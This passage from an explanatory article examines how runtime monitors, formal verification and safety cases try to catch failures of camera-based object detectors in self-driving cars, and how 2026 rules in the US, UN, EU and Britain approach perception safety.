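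In the stop-sign example from the first section, raw scores of 6, 2 and 1 gave "stop sign" a confidence of 0.98. Raw scores of 1, -3 and -4 give exactly the same confidence, because the calculation depends only on the differences between the scores. In the second case, the network may have found very little that resembles a stop sign. A monitor could detect this from the raw scores but not from the final confidence alone.

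Fraunhofer IKS considers it more promising to monitor which units are active. Engineers record the patterns of active units for the training images, and the monitor compares each new image's pattern with them. Suppose a layer has six units, and stop signs in training produced the patterns 110010, 110011 and 111010, where 1 means active. If the network labels a new object a stop sign but the pattern is 001101, the monitor flags it because the pattern differs from each of the training patterns in at least five of the six positions.

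This monitor depends on the features the network has learned. If a network recognises stop signs by any red patch with white marks, a red shop sign produces a familiar pattern, so the monitor gives no warning. Superposition can also hide a problem. In the example with three features in two units, a stop sign in front of trees produced the same activations as an empty patch, so a monitor reading those activations would find nothing unusual.

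Another monitor uses a second network that compresses each image into a short description and then reconstructs the image from it. The monitor outputs the reconstruction error, which is usually small for familiar things and larger for new ones. However, if the monitor averages the error over the whole image, a small, strange object barely changes the result. A sign 32 pixels wide, for example, fills only 2% of an image 224 pixels wide and high. Some new objects also produce little error because their plain surfaces are easy to reconstruct.

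A monitor that checks only the confidence scores of existing boxes cannot flag an object that has no box. Two of the 2026 studies described earlier indicate how often detectors can miss objects this way. Florez-Zela's detector failed to match more than a fifth of annotated pedestrians even at a very low threshold, though some of them may have been tiny or mostly hidden. Zlotnikov and colleagues found that objects in unusual scenes often had no box. Neither study tested a complete car monitor, which could also use lidar or earlier frames.

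Even a good monitor produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 1 detection in 1,000 is wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of wrong detections and 1% of correct ones. Out of 100,000 detections, it flags 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 999 of the correct ones, so only about 1 warning in 12 is justified. Stopping for every warning would make the car unusable and could cause rear-end collisions. A milder response, such as slowing down, is easier to accept, but the car may still be moving when it reaches an object in its path. Asking a remote worker can also fail, as it did with the school bus in Austin.

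### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove a statement about every image in a defined set, whereas tests and monitors check individual images. A program called a verifier takes a network, an image and a limit on how much the image may change, then tries to prove that no change within that limit alters the network's answer.

Suppose a tiny network computes its answer from two pixels, p and q:

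h = ReLU(2p - q)

lead = h - 0.5

The lead is the amount by which "stop sign" outscores the next class. For an image with p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, h is 1.3 and the lead is 0.8. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the worst case is p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, which gives a lead of 0.5. Since this is above zero, the answer is "stop sign" for every combination in that range, and no one has to test each one. If each pixel may change by up to 0.4, the worst case gives a lead of -0.4, so the answer is not guaranteed.

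A verifier can calculate the range of possible values at each layer of a network from the ranges at the layer before. In a large network, these ranges often become too wide because the calculation ignores that many units' values rise and fall together, so the verifier may fail to prove something that is true. An exact method can consider separately whether each ReLU unit is on or off, but 50 units that could be either have about 1,100 trillion combinations. More efficient methods skip most of these combinations, but the computation required still limits what they can prove about networks the size of a car's detector.

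The proof also covers only small changes around one image. In the next frame, the sign is larger and the leaves behind it have moved, which usually changes many pixels by more than the proof allows. A sticker changes a few pixels a great deal, so the proof doesn't cover it either.

A more basic obstacle is that "recognises every stop sign" has no formal specification. Engineers would have to define all the images that contain a stop sign, including those with faded paint, snow or a branch across the sign. A correct formula for this would be a perfect stop-sign detector. Engineers can write a narrower specification for a computer-generated sign whose angle, distance and brightness vary within set limits, but a proof based on it would apply only to signs as the program draws them.

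Rules about the planner are much easier to specify. The rule "If the object list contains a stop sign, the planned path must stop before the line" refers only to named quantities, and separate software can check it for every path. But if the detector misses a stop sign, the car can drive through the junction without breaking the rule.

### The safety case

No single test or proof covers the whole system, so companies combine many kinds of evidence in a safety case, the argument that the car is safe enough. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) lists evidence about the vehicle, its use, its risk analysis, its tests and the company's safety management. The company then has to explain why this evidence together is enough to support its claims.

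A claim might be that the car stops at stop signs throughout its service area. The argument could be that the camera detects nearly all signs, the map supplies most of those it misses, and the car slows down at junctions where neither gives a clear result. The evidence would include miss rates for each type of light and background, the overlap between camera and map errors, and records from the road. A reviewer could then question a specific step, for instance by asking how many temporary signs the tests included.

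A safety case can look complete and still leave out the situation that causes a crash. Its quality depends on whether the writers and reviewers think of things like temporary signs, wet leaves and wooden poles. Examining the features inside the detector could help them think of more, but the writers can also build the case from tests alone.

Several standards describe how to build this evidence. ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken circuit. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design or the sensors aren't good enough. Uber's software in Tempe worked as programmed when it deleted an object's history, so ISO 26262 alone would have been a poor fit. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 try to reduce the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones.

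Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) point out in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that neither of these standards explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and they consider ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, the most comprehensive guidance on machine learning in cars. It addresses poor generalisation, robustness and explainability, and recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, names adversarial examples and unpredictable outputs as problems and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. These standards treat better explanations as one way to reduce risk, but they don't require a company to explain every feature in its network.

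### An example of a risk assessment

In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues also published a risk assessment of a camera-based perception system. They used two established methods, one for accidents and one for attacks, to examine five limitations of neural networks.

To assess accident risk under ISO 26262, engineers start with a hazard, such as failing to detect an object. They rate how severe the injury could be (up to 3), how often the situation occurs (up to 4) and how hard it would be for a driver to prevent the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives safety level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require no special level. Missing a stop sign at a busy junction with no driver on board would probably score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is D.

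The method for assessing attacks, from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, rates how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. The table lists the hazards Pavlitska and colleagues identified and the highest attack risk they assigned to each limitation.

| Limitation | Hazard | Highest attack risk |
|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | High |
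| Heavy computation | The car receives detections too late to brake or steer | Medium |
| Poor explainability | Developers can't find failure modes, which remain hidden while the car drives | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | False obstacles trigger wrong manoeuvres | Medium |
| Poor robustness | Deliberately altered objects cause wrong labels or missed detections | High |

They concluded that poor explainability isn't directly hazardous, but that it makes safety validation harder and helps an attacker hide the cause of an error. For this risk, they recommended explanation methods and logging. For the two high risks, they recommended measures that include more varied training data, training on adversarial examples and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

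The ratings are the judgement of three researchers, as they acknowledge, and aren't based on incident data or a wider panel of experts. Some also depend on a driver being present. The team rated false obstacles lower because it assumed that a driver might regain control. In a robotaxi with no driver, the same hazard would usually move up one level. Rating opacity separately may make it look less important than it is, because developers who can't inspect a network have more trouble finding its weaknesses in unfamiliar conditions.

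### United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet, and its plans focus on behaviour. On 15 January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP. Companies would have reported and published information about their cars in exchange for possible exemptions from vehicle standards, and independent assessors would have reviewed the cars' safety. The review could have examined how a company justified its trust in a detector.

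NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. According to Mondaq (2026), the agency expected few companies to take part. Industry groups had objected to the reporting burden, while the National Safety Council wanted the programme to be mandatory. Commenters also raised concerns about the independent assessors.

On 30 July, NHTSA announced work on its first performance standards for automated vehicles. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an industry standards organisation, to gather data for the new standards. The same day, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. Zoox received exemptions from eight existing standards, which concern parts such as wipers, lamps, mirrors and brakes (Hunton, 2026).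 None of the eight includes a test for recognising stop signs. Under the exemption, NHTSA can adjust where and how Zoox operates as the company's technology develops.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that the planned rules would define "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a car passes, and aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. A test might require a car to stop at a partly covered sign from several speeds. It is much harder to write an equally clear test for whether an explanation of the detector is good enough.

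A company could also train its network on the conditions of a fixed test, so a car that stops for the official sign on the official track may still miss a sign in front of wet leaves. Varying the signs and backgrounds without notice would make the tests more informative, but manufacturers would be less certain in advance that their cars would pass.

Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) notes that, until the new standards exist, NHTSA relies on its power to act against safety defects. The agency can investigate dangerous behaviour and press for a recall without knowing which feature caused the behaviour. A company may publish little explanation in the process. In Waymo's recall filings, for example, the field for the cause was blank.

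### The United Nations and the European Union

The UN rules give the safety case a much larger role. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has the same technical content, but the United States, China and Canada can decide whether to put it into national law. An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

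Under the UN rules described in Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so with a safety case, an audited safety management system and results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Regulators check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. After the cars go on sale, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events.

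In an earlier meeting report collected by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules explained that the rules rely more on this evidence than on strict pass/fail tests. A regulator can therefore ask why a company believes its detector will work against unfamiliar backgrounds, but the company can answer with test results and doesn't have to show that the detector responds to an octagon. Under draft guidance, also collected by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers should explain how they apply the comparison with a careful driver, and several approaches are acceptable.

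The rules also require cars to store safety-relevant data. How well investigators can examine a perception error depends partly on whether this includes raw sensor data or only the list of detected objects. The working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so the requirements may become more detailed.

The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the European Commission last amended in March 2026. They combine a review of the manufacturer's safety concept with audits and tests. EU law can incorporate UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules (European Commission proposal, 2025). Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the new regulation to its approval system soon after its adoption.

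The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring an explanation. Providers of high-risk AI systems must make them transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Pavlitska and colleagues cite automated driving as an example of a high-risk application, but the Act doesn't apply this requirement directly to vehicles that fall under EU type approval. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Even if the Commission adopted the same wording for cars, a readable list of detected objects with confidence scores might be enough to comply, although it wouldn't show which features the network used to detect them.

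### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses a human benchmark, requiring the government to set safety principles under which authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes legal responsibility for how each authorised car drives and must keep meeting the requirements after approval. The government has aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, with more detailed rules to follow under the Act.

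The Act creates inspectors who investigate the causes of incidents without assigning blame and who can require companies to provide information. If a car missed a stop sign, an inspector could ask for the recorded images and the network version needed to test the detector again, provided the company had kept them. The Act doesn't require a company to explain its network's features before a car goes on the road.
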